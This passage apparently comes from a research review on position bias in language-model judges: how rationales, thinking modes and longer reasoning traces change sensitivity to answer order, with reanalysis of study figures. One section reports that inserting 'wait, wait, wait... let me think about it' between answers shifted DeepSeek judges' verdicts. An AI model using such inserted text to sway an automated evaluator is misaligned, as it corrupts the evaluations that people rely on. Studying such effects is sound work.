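| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

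On RewardBench, adding a rationale hardly changed GPT-4o's mean absolute gap but more than doubled its mean squared gap. On MT-bench, it reduced the mean absolute gap but nearly doubled the mean squared gap.

The study also let the judges choose among three or five options, or score both answers out of 9 or 99. With two judges and two datasets, this makes 20 comparisons. The mean squared gap was larger with a rationale in all 20, although in one case by only 0.002. The mean absolute gap was larger in 13. For example, when Llama could also declare a tie on RewardBench, the rationale raised its absolute gap from 0.518 to 0.683. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers out of 9, the gap rose from 0.076 to 0.090.

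### How one rationale turns small gaps into large ones

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which the judgment distribution narrows once the judge has written its rationale. Suppose a judge without a rationale gives an answer a 55% chance of being better when it comes first and a 46% chance when it comes second. The order has changed its preference by 9 percentage points.

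Now the judge writes a rationale in each order. In the first, it happens to begin with that answer's strengths, and every later sentence builds on that beginning. The verdict now depends on a text that already argues for one side, so the probability is close to 1. In the other order, the rationale might start with the other answer's strengths and end with a probability close to 0. The gap would then grow from 0.09 to almost 1. If both rationales favored the same answer, the gap would instead shrink to almost 0.

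Sharpening therefore pushes gaps toward one extreme or the other, and the average can stay the same while this happens. Take ten pairs:

| Gaps in the ten pairs | Mean absolute gap | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| One gap of 0.9 and nine of 0 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| Ten gaps of 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

GPT-4o's results on RewardBench with a rationale, 0.086 and 0.083, are very close to the first row. The two averages can be this close to each other only if nearly every gap is near 0 or 1, so the preference must have reversed almost completely on roughly 8% of pairs. Without a rationale, at most 4.6% of pairs can have had a gap of 0.9 or more, because a larger share would put the mean squared gap above the observed 0.037.

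Llama's rationales sharpened its judgments less. Even with a rationale, its mean squared gap on RewardBench was only about half its mean absolute gap, so many of its preferences must have shifted only part of the way from one answer to the other.

Sharpening also hides how weak the judge's original preference was, which matters to anyone who pools the probabilities from both orders to pick a winner.

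Wang and colleagues did find a setting in which intermediate steps reduced position bias. They asked GPT-4o to rank six or seven answers at once, either directly or after comparing every pair in a random sequence, and measured the correlation between where an answer appeared in the prompt and how well it did. GPT-4o tended to favor earlier answers in every version.

| Output | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-bench |
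|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons written before the list | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.033 |
| List written after those comparisons | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| List written directly | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.056 |

The researchers liken the comparisons to a rationale and suggest that intermediate reasoning can reduce bias when the task is hard. But the comparisons are more structured than a free explanation, because the prompt requires the judge to consider every pair and not just the answers it picks out first. The less biased lists were also less accurate. On MT-bench, GPT-4o ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly when it wrote the list directly and 83.7% when it compared the pairs first.

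### Rationales in choices between investments

The clearest increase in position bias comes from a task in which models chose between investment portfolios rather than judging answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) showed models pairs of portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk. They presented every pair in both orders and estimated how much being listed first added to a portfolio's log-odds of being chosen, regardless of what the portfolios offered. In an additional test, four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters explained their reasoning before choosing.

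If two portfolios are equally attractive and the position effect is α, the first is chosen with probability e<sup>α</sup>/(1 + e<sup>α</sup>). The last two columns show this probability, calculated from the estimates.

| Model | Position effect without rationale | Position effect with rationale | Chance of picking the first, without | Chance of picking the first, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% | 93% |
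| Ministral-3-8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% | 24% |

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the rationales may create new ways for the order of the answers to affect the judge's choice, or may just justify a choice that order had already influenced.

More decisive choices could explain part of the increase in the position effect, but not all of it. If a rationale only made choices more decisive, it would multiply the influence of position and of the portfolios' merits by the same factor. In Llama, however, the influence of the merits grew 4.7-fold while the position effect grew 15-fold. In Ministral, the factors were 2.4 and 4.0. In Gemma, the influence of the merits stayed about the same while the position effect tripled.

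The reversal in Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence. Even without a rationale, its estimated position effect changed from 0.305 to about −1 when Buchanan and Foster used randomly drawn pairs of portfolios instead of their main set. The effect depends heavily on which portfolios are being compared, so a single average describes it poorly. The paper also gives no standard errors for any of the estimates with a rationale.

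These effects matter more when the options are close. In a separate test of seven models without rationales, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model valued the two portfolios about equally. A rationale that strengthens the position effect would therefore distort the most choices when the options are nearly tied.

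### Analyzing each answer separately

If the order of the answers can influence what a judge writes, one remedy is to have it write about each answer without seeing the other. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, PRePair, in *The Comparative Trap*. The judge first analyzes each answer in a separate prompt, then receives both answers and both analyses and picks a winner.

Jeong and colleagues got the idea from reading the judge's rationales for 100 wrong verdicts on pairs in which the worse answer looked better on the surface. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it. The researchers concluded that presenting the answers side by side draws the judge toward superficial qualities.

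They then tested several prompts on 319 such pairs from a benchmark called LLMBar. The table gives the accuracy of three of the judges.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.1% | 68.0% | 85.9% |
| Rationale comparing the answers | 31.7% | 63.0% | 83.1% |
| Separate analyses, written in one prompt | 37.6% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| PRePair | 54.2% | 78.1% | 86.2% |

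Writing an ordinary rationale made all three judges less accurate. PRePair helped the two weaker judges a lot. Most of the benefit came from hiding the other answer, since telling the judge to discuss the answers one at a time added little. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from either version. On MT-bench, where the pairs were not designed to mislead, PRePair brought no clear improvement.

PRePair should also reduce position bias, because the judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other, so their order can affect only the final comparison. But Jeong and colleagues report accuracy, not how often the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, so their results do not show whether PRePair reduces the bias.

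The design of the final step also matters. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes a version of the PRePair prompting method that instructs the judge to give another brief explanation before choosing. The judge writes that explanation after seeing both answers, so their order can influence it as it would any other rationale.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. Qwen3-4B improved most on mathematics and code, where working through the problem can expose an error in one of the answers. When the choice is between a safe portfolio and a riskier one with a higher return, there is no such error to find, so a longer explanation doesn't settle the question.

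But reasoning can make judgments more stable even when there is no correct answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five models. Thinking made moral verdicts more consistent across demographic groups in three models and less consistent in none. The study did not test the effect of answer order, but it weakens the case that the lack of a correct answer alone explains the investment results.

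The task also cannot explain why GPT-4o failed to benefit on RewardBench, the same benchmark that Jayarao and colleagues used. The judge's ability probably matters here. On the Reasoning category, GPT-4o was right 91.4% of the time with a brief rationale and 91.3% without one, so the rationale added little to what it could already work out. Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% without thinking and had much more room to improve. The contrast between Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 on hard pairs also fits this explanation.

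But writing a rationale does not always reduce position bias in weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Reasoning rose from 55.8% to 75.6% when it wrote a brief rationale, but its mean absolute gap across the whole benchmark grew slightly. The same model had the largest increase in position bias in the investment task. A rationale can evidently help a judge find the better answer on many pairs while leaving it at least as sensitive to order on the rest.

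The kind of rationale may matter more than the size of the model. Qwen3-4B, which improved, wrote a thinking trace in which it could change course. Wang and colleagues asked for a short explanation, and Buchanan and Foster also prompted their models to explain themselves. Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Qwen3-4B, did worse under such a prompt. But the task was different too, so this comparison cannot show which change was responsible. The length of thinking also varies widely between models. In the moral judgment study, thinking mode averaged 33 tokens per call for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

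The studies also used different measures. Jayarao and colleagues counted verdicts, while Wang and colleagues measured probabilities. The mean squared gap can rise a lot without many more verdicts flipping. If swapping the answers moves the probability that one of them wins from 55% to 46%, the verdict has already flipped, and sharpening those probabilities widens the gap without adding another flip.

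Wang and colleagues do not report a flip rate, but their other results allow an estimate. In one test on RewardBench, the judge could declare a tie, and the researchers combined its verdicts from the two orders. The combined result was a tie if the judge had picked opposite winners or had declared a tie both times. A tie counts as half an error in their accuracy measure and a quarter in their mean squared error, while a wrong winner counts as one full error in both. This gives:

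share of ties = 4 × (error rate − mean squared error)

| Judge | Opposite winners or two ties, with rationale | Opposite winners or two ties, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 79% |

The same formula is accurate to within about a point in another part of the study, where the researchers do report tie rates. Measured by verdicts, then, the rationale barely changed either judge. The choice of measure explains why GPT-4o's rationale looks so harmful when judged by squared gaps, but not why thinking helped Qwen3-4B so much more.

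The number of rationales also matters. Wang and colleagues generated only one per order, always taking the most probable next token. In the example of sharpening, the two rationales produced a gap of almost 1. If the judge had written 100 rationales in each order, 55 might have favored the answer when it came first and 46 when it came second. The gap between those averages would again be 0.09, and the apparent harm from the rationale would have disappeared. A large gap could also persist after 100 rationales, which would mean that order systematically affects what the judge writes.

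Sampling only once per order is especially risky with long reasoning traces, because thinking can add noise to the answers. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) asked two models the same closed-ended medical questions three times with thinking on and off, at the same temperature. Thinking lowered consistency by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL.

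## Reasoning models compared with other judges across model families

Turning thinking on or off in Qwen3-4B changes what the judge writes but not its weights. Most studies of reasoning judges instead compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly, so other differences between the two models can also affect the result.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, limited this problem by choosing related models. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer that answers without a thinking trace, and Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, with R1-70b, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's output. GPT-4o was the fifth judge. The paper's main claim is that reasoning models prefer whichever answer comes last.

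### DeepSeek-R1 and its closest relatives

The judges compared pairs of answers from four public preference datasets, which label one answer in each pair as better. The researchers put the better answer first in every pair, then second in every pair. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy in those two conditions.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 61% / 93% | 59% / 79% |
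| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 60% / 85% | 71% / 82% | 76% / 79% | 73% / 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90% / 65% | 76% / 73% | about 75% / 68% | 70% / 68% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 61% / 72% | 73% / 68% | 81% / 86% | 62% / 71% |
| GPT-4o | 84% / 70% | 73% / 69% | 82% / 76% | 69% / 76% |

The approximate figure for Llama follows from the average over the five judges.

The gap between the two accuracies is the directional bias. R1 favored the second answer by an average of 11 points over the four datasets, which fits the headline finding. But V3 favored it by 34.5 points, about three times as much. If V3 is the right comparison, reasoning was associated with a much weaker preference for the second answer.

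The other two models moved in the opposite direction. Llama leaned toward the first answer by about 9 points, and R1-70b leaned toward the second by 5. R1-70b's average lean is smaller only because Llama was so biased on Emerton-DPO. On the other three datasets, R1-70b's gaps are typically a little larger than Llama's, and on Orca-DPO it favored the first answer. These comparisons don't support the claim that reasoning generally pushes judges toward the last answer, or that it always reduces position bias.

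Wang and colleagues also report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that matched those in a baseline run when the better answer was moved to a fixed slot. R1 did no better than V3 on this measure, averaging 82% over both slots and all four datasets, compared with 85% for V3 and 81% for R1-70b.

V3's figure is too high, though. On Orca-DPO, its accuracy rose from 74% in the baseline to 91% with the better answer second, while its robustness rate implies that only 8% of verdicts changed. Accuracy cannot move by 17 points unless at least 17% of verdicts change. The same problem occurs on Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO. Replacing the three impossible rates with the highest values that the accuracies allow lowers V3's figure to about 82%, level with R1's. One of the accuracies may be wrong instead, since another table in the paper lists V3's accuracy on Truthy-DPO as 69% rather than 59%. R1 would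 still lean much less toward one position than V3.

### A smaller lean with equally unstable verdicts

R1 can have a much smaller directional bias than V3 and still change its verdict about as often when the answers are swapped, because flips toward the first answer and flips toward the second cancel out in the directional measure. The Emerton-DPO results show how large this effect could be.

The baseline seems to have mixed the two orders about evenly. If so, about half the pairs kept their order when the researchers moved every better answer to the first slot, and the other half kept it when they moved every better answer to the second. Adding the shares of changed verdicts in the two tests then gives:

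changed verdicts, both tests = flip rate + disagreement within the same order

This total was 60% for V3 and 65% for R1, so the two judges were about equally unstable. V3's net lean toward the second slot was 54 points, leaving 6 points for flips that canceled out and for noise. R1's net lean was 25 points, leaving 40.

Some of those 40 points probably come from sampling. All the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, where chance can affect every step of a long trace but only a few tokens of a bare verdict. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the results, which makes the accuracies steadier but doesn't remove the noise from the robustness rates. Comparing the three runs would have shown how much of R1's instability was unrelated to position.

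### Factual questions

Reasoning looked more helpful on multiple-choice questions, which have a correct answer. The models answered ten-option questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, with the correct option placed first, last or in a random position.

In all four subjects, V3 was more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last. In chemistry, its accuracy was 57% and 37%, respectively, while R1's was 92% and 91%. In pairs, V3 instead strongly preferred the second answer, so even one model's position bias can depend on the format of the task.

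R1 answered nearly all the chemistry and mathematics questions correctly, which left little room for position to affect its choices. Psychology is a fairer test because the two models were about equally accurate there, at 81% for V3 and 83% for R1 with the options in random order. When the correct option came last, V3's accuracy fell by 8 points and R1's by 1. This is decent evidence that something besides higher accuracy made R1 less sensitive to the order of the options.

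The results for R1-70b are hard to use. With the options in random order, it answered about 9% of the psychology questions correctly, roughly what guessing among ten options would give. In the paper's tests of other biases, its accuracy on the same subject before any manipulation was 71% to 75%. The low score seems more likely to come from unfinished answers, or a failure to extract them, than from such a large loss of knowledge.

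### Inserting "wait" between the answers

Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models treat the first answer as a preliminary thought and the second as the conclusion, because their training examples usually contain long reasoning followed by a final answer. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers in the preference datasets. The phrase increased the DeepSeek models' preference for the second answer. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias", meaning that words that merely imitate reflection affect the verdict.

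Adding a few words between the answers can change the bias, but the experiment doesn't establish why. V3 showed a similar pattern although it writes no thinking trace, and the researchers attribute the similarity to training data that the DeepSeek models share. A simpler explanation is that the judge could be taking the phrase as a comment on quality, since a person who wrote "wait" after one answer and then gave another would usually be withdrawing the first. The study didn't test a neutral phrase in the same place, which would have helped distinguish a reaction to reflective wording from a reaction to any interruption.

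Asking the judge to reflect did not remove the bias either. On Truthy-DPO, the researchers instructed R1 to check its reasoning for bias and correct any it found. Its accuracy went from 74% to 72% with the better answer first, and from 78% to 80% with the better answer second, so the gap grew from 4 to 8 points. An instruction that specifically mentioned position reduced the gap to 1 point. Changes this small could be noise at a temperature of 0.7, but there is no sign that general self-reflection helped.

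### Four audits from 2026

Newer audits cover many more models, though they seldom pair a reasoning model with a closely related one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used answers from public preference datasets, including the four above. Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark from lightly edited versions of the same stories. *Reliability without Validity* used established judge benchmarks, and *BayesJudge* used summaries of news articles. The judges differed widely in how much they reasoned before giving a verdict.

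| Answer pairs | Judges | Text and reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 439 pairs from preference datasets | Seven language models | All wrote a short explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also used hidden reasoning at low effort, which was off in the other five. |
| 193 pairs of edited stories | 27 models and settings | Ratings only, with no written explanation. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort and, as a separate entry, with reasoning off. |
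| MT-bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench | 21 language models | Free-form text. The researchers suppressed the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. |
| 1,000 pairs of summaries | Three language models | None visible. The prompt allowed only a single letter. |

### Position bias almost gone in newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated, a control that most swap tests leave out. They sent each original prompt twice and the swapped version once, then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. They call this difference the excess. It can understate the effect of order, but only slightly for these judges.

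| Judge | Hidden reasoning | Changed after swap | Changed on repetition | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Off | 41% | 4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Off | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low effort | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low effort | 4% | 3% | 1 |

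The two judges from 2024 still favored the first answer strongly. Among the five from 2026, the excess was at most 6 points, and none met the paper's standard for a bias, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 5 points. The intervals for Qwen and Haiku reach 10 and 9 points, so those two could still have a modest bias. More than half of their changed verdicts would probably have changed without the swap.

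Hidden reasoning cannot explain most of the improvement, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 did as well without it as GPT-6.1 Sol did with it. The short written explanation cannot account for it either, because GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same instruction to write one. Something else changed between the generations, but this design cannot show what it was.

The audit mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and generate no text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 points. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing them with Qwen comes close to comparing one model with and without an explanation. Their excess was 8 and 14 points respectively, against 6 for Qwen with its explanation. Only Clef's figure is clearly higher than Qwen's, as the intervals for Perplexity Decider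 and Qwen overlap heavily. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning, the form of the request and how the verdict was read also differ, so the missing explanation need not be the cause.

A raw flip rate can be misleading because it includes verdicts that would have changed even without a swap. Qwen changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and Perplexity Decider changed 8%, but when they received the same prompt again, Qwen changed 9% and Perplexity Decider changed none.

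### Nearly identical stories

Mazur's results seem to show the opposite. The median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it picked a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort flipped on 66%, the highest rate in the benchmark.

According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of third-party notes on the benchmark's published data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made the pairs by separately applying the same limited edit to the same story. The judges saw the two edited stories but not the editing instruction. They rated each from 1 to 7, then chose one, declared a tie or reported that they had too little information.

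Noise alone cannot produce a flip rate above 50% when the judge picks a winner each time, so it does not fully explain GPT-5.4's rate. The median rate is below 50%, but the benchmark also reports which position the judges favored. On average, they picked the story shown first 63.3% of the time, a directional bias of about 27 points, and rated it 0.26 points higher than they otherwise would have. Mistral Large 3 tended to favor the second story instead.

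A few judges were much more stable. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had low flip rates and made clear choices on most pairs. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it often declared a tie and picked a winner in both orders on only 55% of pairs. A tie is a reasonable verdict on two nearly identical stories, but because of these ties, MiMo's flip rate covers an easier set of pairs than the rates of judges that always choose.

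Mazur built the benchmark after noticing that GPT-5.4 kept choosing the first answer in everyday comparisons, so GPT-5.4's last place is less surprising than it would be in a test designed without that model in mind. Nearly all the stories also fall into one general category, and all the edits come from the same two models.

### High repeatability with strong bias

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0 and collected about 541,000 judgments. It measures position bias on MT-bench as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Doubling that distance gives the size of the directional bias, but not which slot it favors.

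| Judge | Distance from one half | Directional bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 38.4 |

The conversion assumes that the judge always picks a winner. If ties are possible and count against the first slot, a judge that has no position bias but ties on 10% of pairs would appear to have a bias of 10 points.

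Gemini 2.5 Flash joins Qwen3-8B as a judge that is highly repeatable and strongly biased. Its test-retest reliability was 0.988.

The paper states that reasoning and frontier models have less position bias, but its evidence for the effect of reasoning is weak. Before the tests, the researchers predicted that three models with a thinking mode, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini did. More importantly, they tested all three with their built-in reasoning suppressed, partly so that long traces would not use up the space for the verdict.

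It is less certain whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B reasoned before choosing. All three can produce thinking traces, and the list of models with suppressed reasoning omits them. If they did reason, the reasoning judges would include both the least biased judge in the audit and the two most biased.

### A strong lean toward the second summary

In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second slot determined its choice on nearly 80% of the 1,000 pairs of summaries. On the same pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little preference for either slot.

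Its statistical model separates quality from position by using the fact that a swap reverses only one of them. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A because of its content, and let β be the effect of being shown first. The log-odds that A beats B are then:

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Half the sum of the two lines is 2θ, and half their difference is 2β. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek. With these values, a judge forced to choose between two equally good summaries would pick the second 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively.

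Haiku's result is hard to reconcile with the audit of 21 judges, in which the same model's directional bias on MT-bench was about 8 points. Both audits used temperature 0, but their tasks differed, and the judges of summaries could output only a letter, whereas those in the larger audit also produced some text. Because both the task and the output changed, the comparison doesn't establish that producing text removed a bias of nearly 80 points. Running Haiku on the summaries with and without a rationale would test the effect of the text separately.

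### Do near-tie pairs explain the conflict?

The formula for the summaries also shows why the same judge could look nearly unbiased in one audit and badly biased in another. If the judge always picks the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, the winner changes after a swap whenever position outweighs content (|θ| < |β|).

Suppose β is 0.5. In a dataset where θ is spread evenly between −5 and 5, the judge flips on 10% of pairs. In a dataset of more similar answers, where θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, it flips on 50%. The judge's preference for the first slot is the same in both, but it decides the winner in a larger share of pairs in the second dataset.

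Several results support this explanation. In more than 150,000 evaluations, Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text. Lukassen and colleagues found something similar using the probabilities that typed decision models gave their verdicts. Across most of their bias tests, including the swap, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The median flip rate was 45% on Mazur's edited stories but only 9% for the judges tested on MT-bench in *Reliability without Validity*.

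Whether a pair is a near-tie also depends on the judge. JudgeBench has correct answers, but a judge that cannot work them out may see little difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Llama 3.3's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, where its verdict matched the label on only 66% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label on about 96%, and their flip rates were around two-fifths lower on JudgeBench than on MT-bench. Reasoning could reduce position bias by helping a judge find a clear winner in a pair that looks close, but it cannot help in this way when the pair is two edited stories of equal quality.

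Near-ties cannot explain all of the position bias, however, because judges differ greatly on identical pairs. On the same preference data, GPT-4o had an excess of 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 an excess of 3. On the summaries, order affected more than six times as many results for Haiku as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the summaries had been indistinguishable, DeepSeek could hardly have kept the same result on the other 858 pairs without declaring many ties.

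DeepSeek V3.2 reverses the expected pattern of more bias when the answers are more alike. It was one of the most stable judges on Mazur's near-identical stories but the third most biased of the 21 judges on MT-bench, where most pairs differ more. Its reasoning was turned off on MT-bench and may have been on in Mazur's benchmark, which could explain the difference. Or its preference for a slot may depend on the kind of text, much as V3's changed when it judged lists of ten options instead of pairs.

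The similarity of the answers therefore explains much of the difference between the audits' overall flip rates, but not which judges strongly prefer one position or why that preference changes between tasks.

### What else differs between the models

A comparison between two models measures the combined effect of all their differences. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason using methods and data that it did not use in the same way for V3, and that training may have changed how R1 processes two answers even before it writes a trace. R1-70b was trained on R1's output, so it could have picked up R1's preferences as well as its reasoning. That would fit the results, in which Llama favors the first answer and R1-70b slightly favors the second.

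Release dates also complicate the comparison, because most reasoning models are newer than the judges researchers compare them with. Newer judges, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, are less biased even with reasoning off. Developers may also have trained the newer models on swapped pairs or on data from earlier bias tests. The preference datasets that Lukassen and colleagues used are public, so the models may have seen the questions and the preferred answers. The researchers also could not run GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash without reasoning, because both models require it.

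Averaging over many models does not isolate the effect of reasoning. If the reasoning models in a sample are also larger, more recent and more accurate, they can have less position bias as a group even if the reasoning trace does nothing to reduce it. A benchmark might also include one reasoning model with an unusually strong preference for the first answer, which would make reasoning look harmful.

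The GPT-5.4 entries in Mazur's benchmark come closest to avoiding this because they include the same model with reasoning off and at high effort. The high-effort entry had the highest flip rate of all, so the entry without reasoning must have flipped less often on the same stories. *Ingest* confirms that the two settings were ranked separately on the leaderboard but does not give the size of the difference. Each order was run only once, so part of the difference could be noise, although noise alone would not raise the high-effort entry's flip rate to 66%. For this model and these near-tie pairs, more reasoning went with more position bias, whereas thinking reduced position bias for Qwen3-4B on mathematics and code.

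## Whether longer reasoning brings more or less position bias

Switching a judge's reasoning on or off does not show what happens to position bias as the trace gets longer. A reasoning model thinks longer about some pairs than others. If its longest traces most often end in verdicts that depend on order, the extra thinking may be adding position bias, or the pairs that take longest to judge may also be the easiest to flip. Here is an invented judge for which only the second explanation is true:

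| Pairs | Average trace | Flip rate without thinking | Flip rate with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 500 tokens | 10% | 2% |
| Close call | 3,000 tokens | 50% | 30% |

Thinking reduces flips on both kinds of pair, but pairs with long traces still flip 15 times as often as pairs with short ones. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that long reasoning is harmful.

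### Longer traces on multiple-choice questions

The main evidence that position bias grows with reasoning length comes from multiple-choice questions. In *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), Xiao Wang tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, two models prompted to reason step by step, and the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The tests covered thirteen configurations, with questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA. Wang gave each question a Position Bias Score and compared it with the length of the model's reasoning.

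In twelve of the thirteen configurations, questions with longer traces tended to have higher bias scores after adjusting for accuracy. The partial correlations, which measure the strength of this adjusted relationship, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. Length accounts for about 1% of the variation in bias that accuracy leaves unexplained at the low end of that range, and about 17% at the high end. With traces sorted into quarters by length, bias rose from each quarter to the next in all twelve configurations of the four smaller models.

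The full R1 scored 0.019 overall but 0.071 in the longest quarter. If the overall score is a plain average over questions, that quarter accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, and the other three average about 0.002. The paper concludes that high accuracy hides the effect of length without removing its cause. Tamba (2026) makes a similar argument in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, and warns that reshuffling the options only once mixes position bias with noise.

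Choosing among options differs from judging two answers, where there may be no correct choice for the model to reach by reasoning. The options are also usually short and labeled with letters, so a preference for the first one may partly be a preference for "A". DeepSeek-V3's position bias, for example, differed between the two formats.

Other results seem to show the opposite, even for multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from 15.3 points to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. But they compared reasoning with direct answers on the same questions, whereas *More Thinking, More Bias* compared questions that took more reasoning with questions that took less. Both findings can therefore be true, as they are for the invented judge.

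### Why adjusting for accuracy is not enough

Difficulty could instead explain why longer reasoning goes with more position bias. A hard question takes more steps to work through, and a model that still has no answer at the end must guess, so the position of the options can affect its choice. Similarly, a pairwise judge could reason longer about two answers of nearly equal quality and then choose by position.

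*More Thinking, More Bias* adjusts for accuracy, but accuracy captures difficulty only in part. A model may get two questions right equally often and be much less sure of one of them. To see how much this matters, write *L* for length, *B* for bias, *E* for the error rate and *r* for the correlation between any two of them. The partial correlation of length and bias is:

(*r*<sub>LB</sub> − *r*<sub>LE</sub> · *r*<sub>BE</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>LE</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BE</sub>²))

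Suppose that length has no effect on bias, and that difficulty affects length, bias and errors separately, with a correlation of 0.7 in each case. Any two of those three then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. By the formula, adjusting for accuracy lowers the false association between length and bias from 0.49 to (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 0.33, which is still well inside the range the study reports.

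One finding in the paper suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain why longer reasoning comes with more position bias. When the models answered directly, their position bias did not correlate with the length of the reasoning traces for the same questions. If long traces only marked the questions on which a model guesses, its direct answers to those questions should have been more biased too. This evidence isn't decisive, because trace length could be a poor guide to which direct answers are guesses. A problem that takes 300 tokens to solve may be just as impossible to answer in one step as a problem that takes 3,000.

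The study also tested for cause by cutting traces off partway, letting the model continue from there, and measuring how often the new ending moved to an option in the position the model favored. For the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter model, this happened 16% of the time after early cuts and 32% after late ones.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researcher decides where to cut. But the study grouped the cuts by how many tokens came before them, so the late group contains only long traces, which probably come from harder questions. Unless the same questions appear in every group, difficulty could explain some of the rise from 16% to 32%. Using only questions with long traces, and cutting each trace both early and late, would remove that problem.

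If the rise survives such a check, sharpening could be responsible, since *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that deeper reasoning traces made models more confident in the answer they were already leaning toward.

### When bias lengthens the trace

Bias can also make reasoning longer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated a reasoning model's initial guess by forcing it to answer each question immediately, 64 times. They compared these guesses with the answer it gave after reasoning, and split the questions into halves by how much the two differed. Across three models and three sets of questions, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half where they differed more. On a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,214 tokens in that half and 2,966 in the other.

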